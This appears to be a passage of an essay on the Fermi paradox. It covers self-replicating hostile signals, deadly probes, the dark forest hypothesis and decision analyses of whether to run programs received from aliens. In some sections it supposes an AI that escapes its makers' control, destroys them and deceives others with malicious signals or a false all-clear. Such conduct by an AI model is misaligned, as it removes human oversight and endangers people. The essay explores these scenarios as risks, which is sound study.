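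The senders couldn't limit detection to advanced receivers just by making the signal faint. A signal that is slightly too weak for a primitive receiver 1,000 light-years away is 100 times stronger at 100 light-years and 100 times weaker at 10,000. A signal that takes a lot of computing to recognise, such as one spread over a wide band in a pattern that receivers must search for, would work over a much greater range of distances. Close to the host, though, even a disguised signal would appear as unexplained radio power, which Croft's method measures.

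Hiding the message would also let more civilizations escape, and the explanation works only if almost none do. If the naive stage lasts 30 years and the message becomes detectable only in the last ten, receivers have a third of the time to find, collect and run it before they have an AI that recognises the trap.

Unlike the idea of a finished outbreak, Barnett's suggestion implies roughly when we should be able to find a message. We can already run large AI models, so a message meant for civilizations that can run an AI should be coming within our reach about now. If we build a powerful AI, it should be able to find the message, even though it would be too late for the message to work on us. If that AI searched thoroughly and found nothing, that would be strong evidence against Barnett's suggestion.

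### Survivors who keep quiet

The civilizations that escape might avoid transmitting. *The 'Great Silence'* notes that anyone who believed in deadly probes would be careful about leaking radio waves. Brin also imagined a gentler motive for silence, and Science Frontiers quotes his image of a nursery where "adults speak softly" so as not to disturb a child.

If survivors stayed quiet, that would explain why we hear no friendly beacons or ordinary radio traffic. It wouldn't explain why we hear no hosts, since a host has to transmit to spread the message. Fear of the message is also a reason to stop listening but not to stop sending, since survivors could broadcast warnings without any new risk from it. Hiding would make sense only if they also had an enemy that could attack them physically.

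Ordinary radio leakage from a planet whose inhabitants were not trying to hide would be evidence against this version, but we could hardly detect any yet. Croft cites Michael Garrett's estimate that Earth's transmitters together leak about 400 watts per hertz. Croft's best limit, for Barnard's Star, only six light-years away, is nearly 600 times higher, so a planet there as noisy as ours would have gone unnoticed.

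### Reaching nearly everyone

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord agree with Hart that an answer to the Fermi paradox has to cover almost every civilization. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), they argue that the self-destruction of only 99 percent of other civilizations would do little to resolve the paradox. If the Galaxy had ten million civilizations, 100,000 would be left.

A message affects only civilizations that detect it, decode it and act on it. If 99 percent of civilizations completed each step, 3 percent would still escape, or about 300,000 out of ten million. To leave fewer than one survivor on average, the message would have to fail less than once in ten million attempts. A message can spread well despite failing far more often, as in the outbreak with an *R* of 5, where 95 percent of civilizations are unharmed.

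The message would not affect immune listeners or civilizations that arose before the first transmission. Those earlier civilizations include the original senders, who had the technology to spread across the Galaxy themselves.

The survivors that matter are civilizations that came through the naive stage millions of years ago and have had time to travel. We are still in that stage, so we don't count as one of them.

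### Why hosts would stay at home

The message would also have to explain why we see no ships, probes or large structures. If it kills its hosts and leaves only a simple automatic transmitter, nobody remains to build them. But such a transmitter probably wouldn't last long enough to spread the message widely. An AI capable of maintaining the transmitter could also launch probes, and it could settle the Galaxy more easily than the civilization it replaced.

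Even if the AI's only goal is to transmit, building more transmitters at other stars would help spread the message. If selection favours hosts that use up their whole solar system, as Turchin argues, it should also favour hosts that use neighbouring systems. Hart's argument then applies to the hosts, and the absence of their machines here still needs an explanation.

If travel between stars is impossible, no civilization, host or not, could settle the Galaxy. That alone would explain the absence of ships. The message would then be needed only to explain the absence of signals, which it explains worst.

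In Brin's *Existence*, hosts launch stones instead of broadcasting, so a search for radio signals would find nothing. The Solar System should contain some of these stones, but nobody has searched it closely enough to rule out objects of that size, or small probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that even machines that spread quietly should have reached the Solar System or its neighbourhood by now if any old civilization within reach had sent them. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* argues that most of the motives that might lead a species to colonise need not produce effects astronomers could see.

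### Replicators that need no listeners

Deadly probes could silence more civilizations than messages could. In the version that Brin attributes to the writer Gregory Benford, a paranoid civilization sends out machines that copy themselves throughout the Galaxy and wait. When they pick up radio traffic from a new species, they home in on it with bombs. The victims don't have to be curious or decode anything. The probes can also stay silent, and they destroy civilizations that would otherwise broadcast. *The 'Great Silence'* says the idea fits all the facts even if only one civilization in 10,000 is paranoid.

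The main difficulty is that we are still here. The television series *I Love Lucy*, which Brin mentions, began in 1951. If a probe *d* light-years away detected it and set out at a tenth of the speed of light, it would arrive 11*d* years after the broadcast. Any such probe within about 7 light-years should have reached us by 2026. Our survival therefore excludes active probes in the Solar System and around the nearest few stars, though not farther away. But if probes had filled the Galaxy, there would be one here.

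Carl Sagan and William Newman thought no sensible civilization would build self-replicating probes, because any species clever enough to build one would see the danger to itself and others. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their calculation that, if the number of probes grew exponentially, a single probe could turn the Galaxy's entire mass into copies of itself within 2 million years. Their argument does not resolve the Fermi paradox if just one civilization is reckless. The danger is also less likely to deter a civilization from sending self-replicating messages than from building probes, because a runaway probe can consume its makers' planet, whereas a message harms only those who run it, and its makers know what it does.

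Predators like those in Forgan's model would not eliminate runaway probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) predicts that the numbers of both would rise and fall in cycles.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how far an infection of this sort could have spread between galaxies. In his model, each galaxy has a small constant chance per unit of time, *λ*, of starting an infection. The infection then expands as a sphere at a fixed speed, and every galaxy it reaches stops producing observers. The share of galaxies infected is

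*f* = 1 − *e*^(−*kλ*).

The number *k* depends on the speed, the starting date and the expansion of space. If space didn't expand, its main term would be π*nu*³*T*⁴/3, where *n* is the number of galaxies per unit volume, *u* is the speed and *T* is the time since infections became possible. The volume of each sphere grows with the cube of its age, and adding up the volumes of spheres that started at different times gives the fourth power of *T*.

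If infections began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, half of all galaxies would be infected by now even if only one in a million had ever started an infection. Close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough, because an infection that spreads ten times as fast reaches a thousand times the volume. Raising *λ* tenfold increases the infected share from 50 to 99.9 percent.

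Light-speed messages don't fit this model, which assumes that everything behind the front becomes uninhabitable to observers like us. A signal that passes through a galaxy with no naive civilizations changes nothing there, and new species keep evolving afterwards. The result applies to messages only if hosts also send out machines that fill their galaxies.

Kipping also sees some indirect support for infections. Under the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle for reasoning about our own existence, we should favour hypotheses with more observers like us. If the conditions that produce civilizations also produce infections, the number of observers is proportional to *λ* × *e*^(−*kλ*). That number is greatest when *kλ* = 1, with 63 percent of galaxies infected. Without infections, the same principle would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which we don't see, so something must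 be suppressing observers. Kipping cautions that other causes could suppress them and that there is no agreed theory of such reasoning. The main rival principle treats us as a random member of the observers who actually exist. We can learn little from it here, because observers always find themselves in whatever uninfected regions remain. Even on Kipping's preferred reading, the argument gives little support to messages, since a message removes a civilization only after it has produced observers like us.

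### Fewer civilizations to explain

The simplest answer is that there are very few other civilizations, or none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that the paradox arises because people multiply single best guesses for the chance of life, intelligence and so on, get a large number of civilizations, and are surprised to see none. If some of those chances could be anything from fairly high to almost zero, the average number of civilizations can be large even though an empty Galaxy is quite likely.

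Suppose the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and the chance of a civilization on each is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The average number of civilizations is 5 million, yet there is about a 50 percent chance that we are alone. If a crowded Galaxy would look as silent as ours only 1 percent of the time, observing the silence raises the chance that we are alone to about 99 percent.

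If civilizations are rare, that would explain all the missing signals, visitors, probes and structures without requiring something that reliably destroys civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a substantial chance, even before considering the silent sky, that we are alone in the Galaxy, or even in the observable universe. Their result depends on how little we know about the origin of life. If we found several planets where life had clearly started independently, its origin could no longer plausibly be very unlikely, and civilizations would have to be rare because of later steps, such as the evolution of intelligence. A self-replicating message, by contrast, explains the silence only if many civilizations exist and the message hides nearly all of them.

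AI destroys civilizations in both Michael Garrett's proposal and Turchin's, but in Garrett's, each civilization is destroyed by an AI it built itself. Garrett suggested that the rapid development of AI may stop civilizations before they are securely established on more than one planet, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. No signal passes between civilizations, so there is no reason to expect loud transmitters, and those that never listen to the sky are just as exposed. But because each disaster is separate, it has to happen almost every time to explain the silence, and an AI that outlived its makers might still spread through the Galaxy.

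Both dangers could exist at once, and Garrett's would cause the early deaths that Turchin's argument requires. Civilizations' own AI would then account for most of the missing civilizations, and the message would account only for those it reached before their own AI destroyed them.

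## Whether silence is a rational defence

People who fear contact with other civilizations often recommend silence, but the word covers four policies. A civilization can stop transmitting, or it can stop listening. It can keep listening but refuse to run programs or build devices from the messages it receives. If it already has correspondents, it can break off contact with them.

### What each policy stops

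The danger may come as a broadcast to anyone with a receiver, or as a message tailored to one target after its senders have studied that target's computers, languages or beliefs. It may also come as a physical attack, or from a contact the receivers trust, such as a friendly civilization that has become a host.

| Policy | General broadcast | Message tailored to one target | Physical attack | Infection through a trusted contact |
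|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not transmitting | No protection | Some, because the senders know less about us | Some, if the attackers haven't found us in another way | None while we still run what the contact sends |
| Not listening | Full protection | Full protection | None, and we would miss any warning | Full protection, if we ignore friends too |
| Listening without running or building | Stops programs and blueprints, but not ideas | Weaker, because the senders may know flaws in our software or how to persuade us | None, but we might hear a warning | Good, if we apply the rule to friends too |
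| Cutting links with correspondents | No protection | Only if the sender is a former correspondent | None, because they already know where we are | Full protection from then on |

Staying silent doesn't protect a civilization from a general broadcast, because it can become a host without ever sending a message. Humans have used radio for roughly 130 years, so any message that arrives today from more than 65 light-years away left before its senders could have heard us.

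If many civilizations keep quiet, listening can become more dangerous. In Turchin's example of ten million healthy civilizations and one host, a random signal has a 50 percent chance of coming from the host. If nine in ten of the healthy civilizations stopped transmitting, that chance would rise to 91 percent.

Silence makes it harder to write a message tailored to us, since a virus for our computers would require knowledge of our processors. But the main reason people give for not transmitting is fear of physical attack.

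### The case for hiding

The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a dark forest. In the novel, survival is each civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. No civilization can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. A weak civilization may also become dangerous before anyone can check on it again. A civilization that finds another therefore attacks it, and those that understand this hide.

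The argument needs few assumptions about what aliens are like. Lane points out in *Self-Preservation and Information* that survival helps with nearly any other goal, so we can expect aliens to want it even if we know nothing else about them. Observers 100 light-years away who picked up a signal from the 2020s couldn't tell how far our technology had advanced since we sent it. Lane adds that even a primitive species could endanger an advanced one by broadcasting its position to somebody stronger.

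Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) separates the case for hiding from the case for shooting. Hiding is better than transmitting when

*xyM* > *B* + *C*.

Here *x* is how much transmitting raises the chance of detection, *y* is how much detection raises the chance of destruction, *M* is the loss from extinction, *B* is the benefit of open contact, and *C* is the burden of hiding. If *x* is 1 in 100 and *y* is 1 in 1,000, a civilization should hide whenever *M* is more than 100,000 times the sum of *B* and *C*.

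The case for striking first is weaker. Once two civilizations have found each other, striking first is better only if the other is more than roughly 1 − *q* likely to strike, where *q* is the chance that a strike succeeds. If 70 percent of strikes succeed, the threshold is about 30 percent. Fearing extinction more doesn't lower the threshold further, because a failed strike invites a fatal reply.

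Ou also simulated 100 civilizations that inherit their strategies, with one in ten hostile and a 70 percent success rate for strikes. In all twelve runs, the share that broadcast fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less, while first strikes by the non-hostile civilizations almost died out. Most civilizations could therefore be silent even if few of them attack others. However, Ou assumed that civilizations that don't broadcast are much harder to find.

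In *Too Damned Quiet?*, an essay written in 2005, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggested that silence could arise without anyone deciding to hide, because predators might remove conspicuous species and leave the inconspicuous ones. Some survivors would be prudent. Others might lack the initiative to advertise themselves, or look so unfamiliar that nobody recognises them as alive. Kent thinks that being overlooked could matter more in space than in a forest on Earth, because inhabited planets are probably far apart and hard to find.

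Kent also saw that a predator that silences a loud planet makes itself conspicuous, because distant observers notice that the planet has gone quiet. If the fear of being noticed deterred every predator, loud species would survive. He therefore claims only that predation has made conspicuous species much rarer, in a mixed population of cautious predators and cautious species that stay at home. Even a species that prefers to hide might destroy a noisy neighbour before that neighbour attracted predators to the area.

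Kent argues that conquest takes less effort as technology improves, so that three bored alien students with borrowed laboratory equipment might do it as a holiday project. This is his reply to people who think that advanced aliens would want nothing of ours.

Kent argues that people who send messages shouldn't be reassured, as they sometimes are, by the thought that probably nobody is out there. If nobody receives a message, sending it was pointless, so the relevant question is how likely those who do receive it are to harm us. This is correct, but the same reasoning applies to the benefits, since a message that nobody receives can't bring help either. Kent's argument therefore doesn't show that harm is more likely than help.

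David Brin disputes the assumption that advanced aliens will be kind. On Earth, animals make their greatest sacrifices for close relatives, and selfless help for strangers is rare. People now try to rescue stranded whales, which for most of history they would have eaten. They changed because they learned more about whales, no longer needed the food, and lived in a culture that values concern for outsiders. Intelligent beings descended from solitary tigers might have developed quite different morals.

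Brin considers fair exchange a safer basis for contact than kindness, because many animals trade favours. He supports continued listening but would rather not broadcast our music and literature for free, since they may be all we have to trade. His examples are a good reason not to count on kindness, but they don't show that an attack is likely, because most species on Earth are indifferent to one another.

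### What is left to hide

*Reworking the SETI Paradox* (Cortellesi, 2020) describes a continuum from biosignatures, the signs that life leaves in a planet's air and on its surface, to deliberate messages. Ozone in Earth's air could have revealed life to distant astronomers for at least 1.6 billion years, much longer than oxygen could. Industrial gases and city lights now add evidence of technology, and humans have sent 16 messages to 26 targets. To hide effectively, humans would have to suppress the lights and pollution and also disguise the biosphere.

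The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar complaint about Liu's novel in *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, objecting that Liu seems to have forgotten about very powerful telescopes. Lane's argument for hiding has the same problem. He expects an old and fearful civilization to send probes throughout the Galaxy, which would take about 5 million years at a hundredth of the speed of light. Such a civilization would already be watching Earth, so our silence wouldn't hide us from it. Silence also wouldn't hide us if the zoo hypothesis is right and others are observing us without interfering. Baum and colleagues include this hypothesis among the answers to the Fermi paradox worth considering.

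However, a planet with life needn't have radio telescopes. Brin notes that ordinary radio and television signals fade into the background within about a light-year, while deliberate beams have briefly been many orders of magnitude brighter. Our industry is also recent, so observers 1,000 light-years away would now see a planet without factories. The first traces of our factories would reach them only a century or two before a message we send today.

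Not transmitting therefore protects us mainly from civilizations that could attack Earth but haven't examined its atmosphere closely. Some civilizations might be in this position, perhaps because they have too many planets to check. Against everyone else, *x* in Ou's formula is close to zero, and if it is exactly zero, hiding isn't worthwhile however large the potential loss.

An attacker also has reasons to hesitate. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026) analyses a civilization that has found one neighbour but can't know whether there are others nearby. An unseen civilization might punish the attacker, help it, or destroy the neighbour first. In one example, the neighbour is certain to attack. Over two further rounds, striking first is guaranteed to be the better choice only if the chance that an unseen civilization acts is below 45 percent. Over two hundred rounds, that limit falls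 to 4 percent.

Dam also summarises Janne Korhonen's argument that an attacker would need to identify its target, hit it, destroy it and escape punishment by others. An attacker that was 95 percent sure of each would still have a 19 percent chance of punishment. These arguments weaken the case for attacking, but they don't show that transmitting is safe, because an unseen civilization might attack us as easily as defend us.

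### If everyone only listens

Silence may also deprive a civilization of help it could get through contact. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports Douglas Vakoch's argument that others may be waiting for us to speak first.

The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev thought that universal caution would make the search pointless. In *The SETI Paradox*, he counted 100 search programmes, totalling several years of listening, and only 37 hours of deliberate transmission. If other civilizations also listen far more than they transmit, there is almost nothing for anyone to hear.

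He expressed this by adding a factor to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *f*ₘ × *L*.

The usual factors are the rate of star formation (*R*\*), the share of stars with planets (*f*ₚ), the number of suitable planets in each system (*n*ₑ), the shares of those that develop life (*f*ₗ), intelligence (*f*ᵢ) and communications technology (*f*꜀), and how long a civilization is detectable (*L*). Zaitsev adds *f*ₘ, the share of civilizations with this technology that deliberately transmit. If the other factors give 10,000 civilizations but only one in 100,000 transmits, the expected number of senders is 0.1. Zaitsev's *Rationale for METI* (2011) offers this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, in which each civilization's own SETI leaders frighten it into silence.

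Zaitsev's equation counts only deliberate messages. In 2020, Cortellesi revised the paradox to include pollution, waste heat and biosignatures. In this version, searching is pointless only if every civilization hides all of its traces.

Cortellesi also claims that every good argument against sending is an argument against listening. That goes too far, because a cautious civilization can consistently listen for less cautious ones, as Brin recommends, though this may be unfair to those who take the risk.

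There may also be a way to decide which civilization should transmit. *Mutual detectability* (Kerins 2020) considers two civilizations that have evidence of each other's planets, and argues that the one with the better evidence has the "onus to transmit", provided both can judge which one that is. Kerins recommends looking for Earth-like planets around stars dimmer than the Sun, in the band of sky from which observers can see Earth cross in front of the Sun. Any inhabitants would have an incentive to transmit to us, so we could listen to those systems without sending anything.

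If healthy civilizations kept quiet and hosts of self-replicating messages did not, a search could find messages, but only from hosts.

### A listener's choice

Suppose a civilization detects a message that contains text, pictures and a program. It values its own future at 100 points, so destruction would cost it 100. It makes these guesses:

- If the message is friendly, running the program has a 50 percent chance of bringing help worth 20 points.
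- If the message is hostile, running the program has an 80 percent chance of destroying the civilization.
- If the message is friendly, reading the text and pictures without running the program has a 50 percent chance of bringing help worth 4 points.
- If the message is hostile, reading it without running the program still has a 1 percent chance of destroying the civilization, perhaps because somebody leaks the program.

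Let *s* be the share of such messages that are hostile. Running the program is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 80*s* points on average. Reading it without running it is worth 2(1 − *s*) − *s*, and refusing to listen is worth zero.

| Share of messages that are hostile | Run the program | Read without running | Refuse to listen | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 1.97 | 0 | Run |
| 5% | 5.5 | 1.85 | 0 | Run |
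| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | Read |
| 50% | −35 | 0.5 | 0 | Read |
| 90% | −71 | −0.7 | 0 | Refuse |

If the only choices were to run the program or refuse to listen, refusing would be better once more than 11 percent of messages were hostile. If recipients could also read the program without running it, running it would be best below 9 percent, only reading it would be best between 9 and 67 percent, and refusing to listen would be best above 67 percent.

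The 67 percent threshold depends heavily on how well the civilization can stop people from running the program. If reading a hostile message carried a 10 percent chance of disaster instead of 1 percent, refusing to read would be better once more than 17 percent of messages were hostile. If the chance were 0.1 percent, reading would be worthwhile until 95 percent were hostile. By Turchin's estimate, the hostile share could be that high, and then even careful reading might not be worth the risk.

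### When one loss outweighs everything else

Many people would say that 100 points is far too little for extinction, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Lane cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković in which reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives.

If the loss in the example is a million points and nothing else changes, running the program is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 message in 80,000 is hostile. Even reading messages is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 5,000 are hostile. As the loss grows, both thresholds approach zero, until the civilization refuses every message that could conceivably be hostile. Ou's case for hiding works the same way, since a large enough *M* outweighs any fixed benefit of contact.

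One reply is that refusing to read messages can be fatal too. Suppose that a friendly message has a small chance of warning its readers about a danger they had missed, and so lowers their risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The size of the loss from extinction then multiplies both the benefit and the harm of reading, so however large that loss is, reading remains worthwhile until about 9 percent of messages are hostile. The decision should depend on whether reading or refusing makes extinction less likely, and counting extinction only as a risk of reading assumes in advance that refusing is safer.

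Ou also questions whether survival must come before everything else. Civilizations might accept some danger for the sake of knowledge or moral principle, which would make the conclusions less extreme.

Cortellesi doubts the probabilities because nobody can support a claim about alien hostility before contact. With a loss of a million points, the choice between reading and refusing changes somewhere between a hostile share of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and we can't tell these apart. Cortellesi adds that the same reasoning would oblige us to darken our cities.

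Kent accepts that the probabilities are unknowable, but he thinks people are more likely to neglect small risks of great disasters than to exaggerate them. The replies work best against drastic and permanent measures, such as a ban on all listening. Choosing not to run a program is a much smaller sacrifice, because the receivers can store it and run it later if they change their minds.

### Could everyone stay silent?

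A single sender is enough to break the silence. If 3,000 civilizations each had a 99.9 percent chance of staying silent for good, there would still be a 95 percent chance that at least one transmitted. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* lists universal concealment among the explanations that would have to be extremely reliable, a requirement that messages also fail to meet if they leave too many survivors. Every faction within each civilization would also have to stay silent, and Cortellesi considers it impossible to prevent unauthorized transmissions even on Earth.

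Lane answers that if one civilization in the Galaxy believes in the dark forest and acts on it, the others live in a dark forest whether they believe in it or not. But then the attacks are what keep the Galaxy quiet, and they take time. If the nearest hunter is 100 light-years away and attacks at nearly the speed of light, a newcomer can broadcast for about 200 years before it dies. If one newcomer appeared within range every 10,000 years, there would be only a 2 percent chance that such a broadcast was reaching us now.

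If the nearest hunter is 5,000 light-years away, each newcomer broadcasts for 10,000 years, and on average one broadcast is reaching us at any time. The sky would therefore be quiet only if hunters, or their probes, were close to nearly every newcomer.

Smith asks who would carry out the attacks if everyone were hiding. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, suggest one answer. In Dam's summary, many civilizations see an exposed planet, and each wants it destroyed but would prefer that another attack it. As the number of observers grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* is the value of having the planet destroyed. If the cost is a tenth of the value, the chance approaches 90 percent, so about one exposed planet in ten would still survive and remain audible. The model explains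 how attacks could happen without a species of dedicated hunters, but only if every observer wants the planet destroyed.

In Ou's second simulation, civilizations became afraid by seeing others attacked. They started out believing that almost nobody attacks. When Ou kept this belief fixed, all of them broadcast, even though attacks still happened. When they could learn from the attacks they saw, typically only 10 percent of the established civilizations broadcast.

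Real civilizations might also come to fear an attack through reasoning, without having seen one. Some humans have transmitted messages even though others had reasoned their way to this fear. Fear alone could plausibly make deliberate messages rare, but it probably has not silenced every civilization.

Even if every uninfected civilization stayed silent, a self-replicating message would spread just as fast, because only infected civilizations transmit it. A civilization that refuses to run the message's program slows the spread, protecting itself and every later civilization it would have infected.

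### Warning others about ourselves

James Miller wants humanity to transmit because he thinks Earth may soon become a source of self-replicating messages. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, he and Turchin imagine an AI that escapes our control and spreads by sending malicious signals to other civilizations. They propose that, while we still control our transmitters, we warn those civilizations never to execute, compile or build anything sent from Earth until they have verified that a malicious AI isn't in charge here.

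Miller and Turchin hope that warning other civilizations would help us as well as the recipients. If aliens are already watching Earth, they might treat us better for having warned others. If an AI expected the warning to slow its expansion, it would have less to gain from taking over. The message could also ask recipients to treat an AI well only if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us. These benefits depend on recipients existing, understanding the warning and acting on it. The AI might wait thousands of years to find out whether there are any such recipients.

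They propose using existing transmitters during quiet periods and aiming at distant targets, including the Andromeda galaxy. They argue that distant civilizations would benefit most, because they would have more time between the warning and the AI's arrival. That is true if the AI travels by ship, but a hostile signal moves as fast as the warning. A warning sent ten years before the AI began transmitting would arrive ten years before the AI's signal at any distance.

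Andromeda is also a very difficult target. It is about 2.5 million light-years away, and at that distance the Arecibo-sized dishes in Carrigan's example could send one bit every 19 hours. A message as long as Busch and Reddick's would take 165 years to send. Much larger receiving dishes could allow a faster rate, but transmitters that are free only occasionally would not be enough.

Miller and Turchin dismiss the dark forest objection. They argue that any society able to harm us has probably already noticed life on Earth, and that we will almost certainly have our own superintelligence before an attack could arrive. The second argument is little comfort here, because the reason for the warning is that this superintelligence might be hostile to us.

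They also hope for a "reverse dark forest", in which civilizations stay mostly silent so that a dangerous AI can't tell who is out there and hesitates to expand. This uncertainty might discourage an AI from sending ships that somebody could attack, but it is less likely to prevent a broadcast, because the AI can broadcast without knowing who is listening.

The recipients would also need a reason to believe the warning. One reason is that an AI that wants strangers to run its program would gain little by telling them to run nothing from its own planet. Recipients who heeded a false warning would lose only what Earth's programs could have given them. A warning about other planets' programs deserves more suspicion, because an attacker could denounce every other sender and present its own program as the only safe one.

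The weak point is the exception for an Earth that recipients have verified to be safe, because Miller and Turchin don't explain how anyone could verify this from another star. An AI that had captured our transmitters could send an all-clear. Zaitsev argued more generally in 2006 that nobody can distinguish a peaceful civilization's message from an aggressive one's disguise. In Ou's model, a signal proves goodwill only if a hostile sender would lose at least as much by sending it as it would gain from being trusted, and an all-clear takes almost no resources to send.

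A warning without the exception would be safer, but it would prevent a friendly Earth from ever sharing programs. Miller and Turchin accept a milder form of this drawback, which is that recipients might distrust everything we send later. The 2026 declaration's rule against replying before international consultations would not apply, because the warning isn't a reply.

### Colonies that need each other

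Humanity has no correspondents in space, so it would lose nothing by staying silent. Colonies of one civilization could lose a great deal, because they may rely on one another for science, medicine, warnings and software, including fixes for the flaws that an infection exploits. The same links could also spread an infection quickly, so each colony would have to weigh that danger against the benefits of staying in touch.

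Suppose a colony expects to last 10,000 years and contact makes each year 5 percent better. Cutting all links is worthwhile only if the chance of a fatal infection through them is above about 1 in 100,000 a year, which adds up to roughly 9 percent over the period. A colony that depends on other colonies for survival should accept a much higher risk.

Isolation could also create enemies. Lane expects colonies hundreds or thousands of light-years apart to diverge genetically and culturally until they fear one another, even if they exchange occasional messages. A colony that suddenly stopped answering might look as if it had become a host or was preparing an attack. It couldn't hide from the other colonies, because they would already know where it was. Lane adds that the discovery of one colony would probably reveal the rest, so silence would protect a colony from outsiders only if all the others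 kept silent too.

Colonies could instead limit whose programs they run. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical colonies, a tenth of those that received a dangerous program became infected. If each colony ran programs from fewer than ten others, an infected colony would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out. The colonies could still exchange text, pictures and measurements with everyone, but a software repair would have to pass through several colonies to reach the rest, and each would have to decide whether to trust it.
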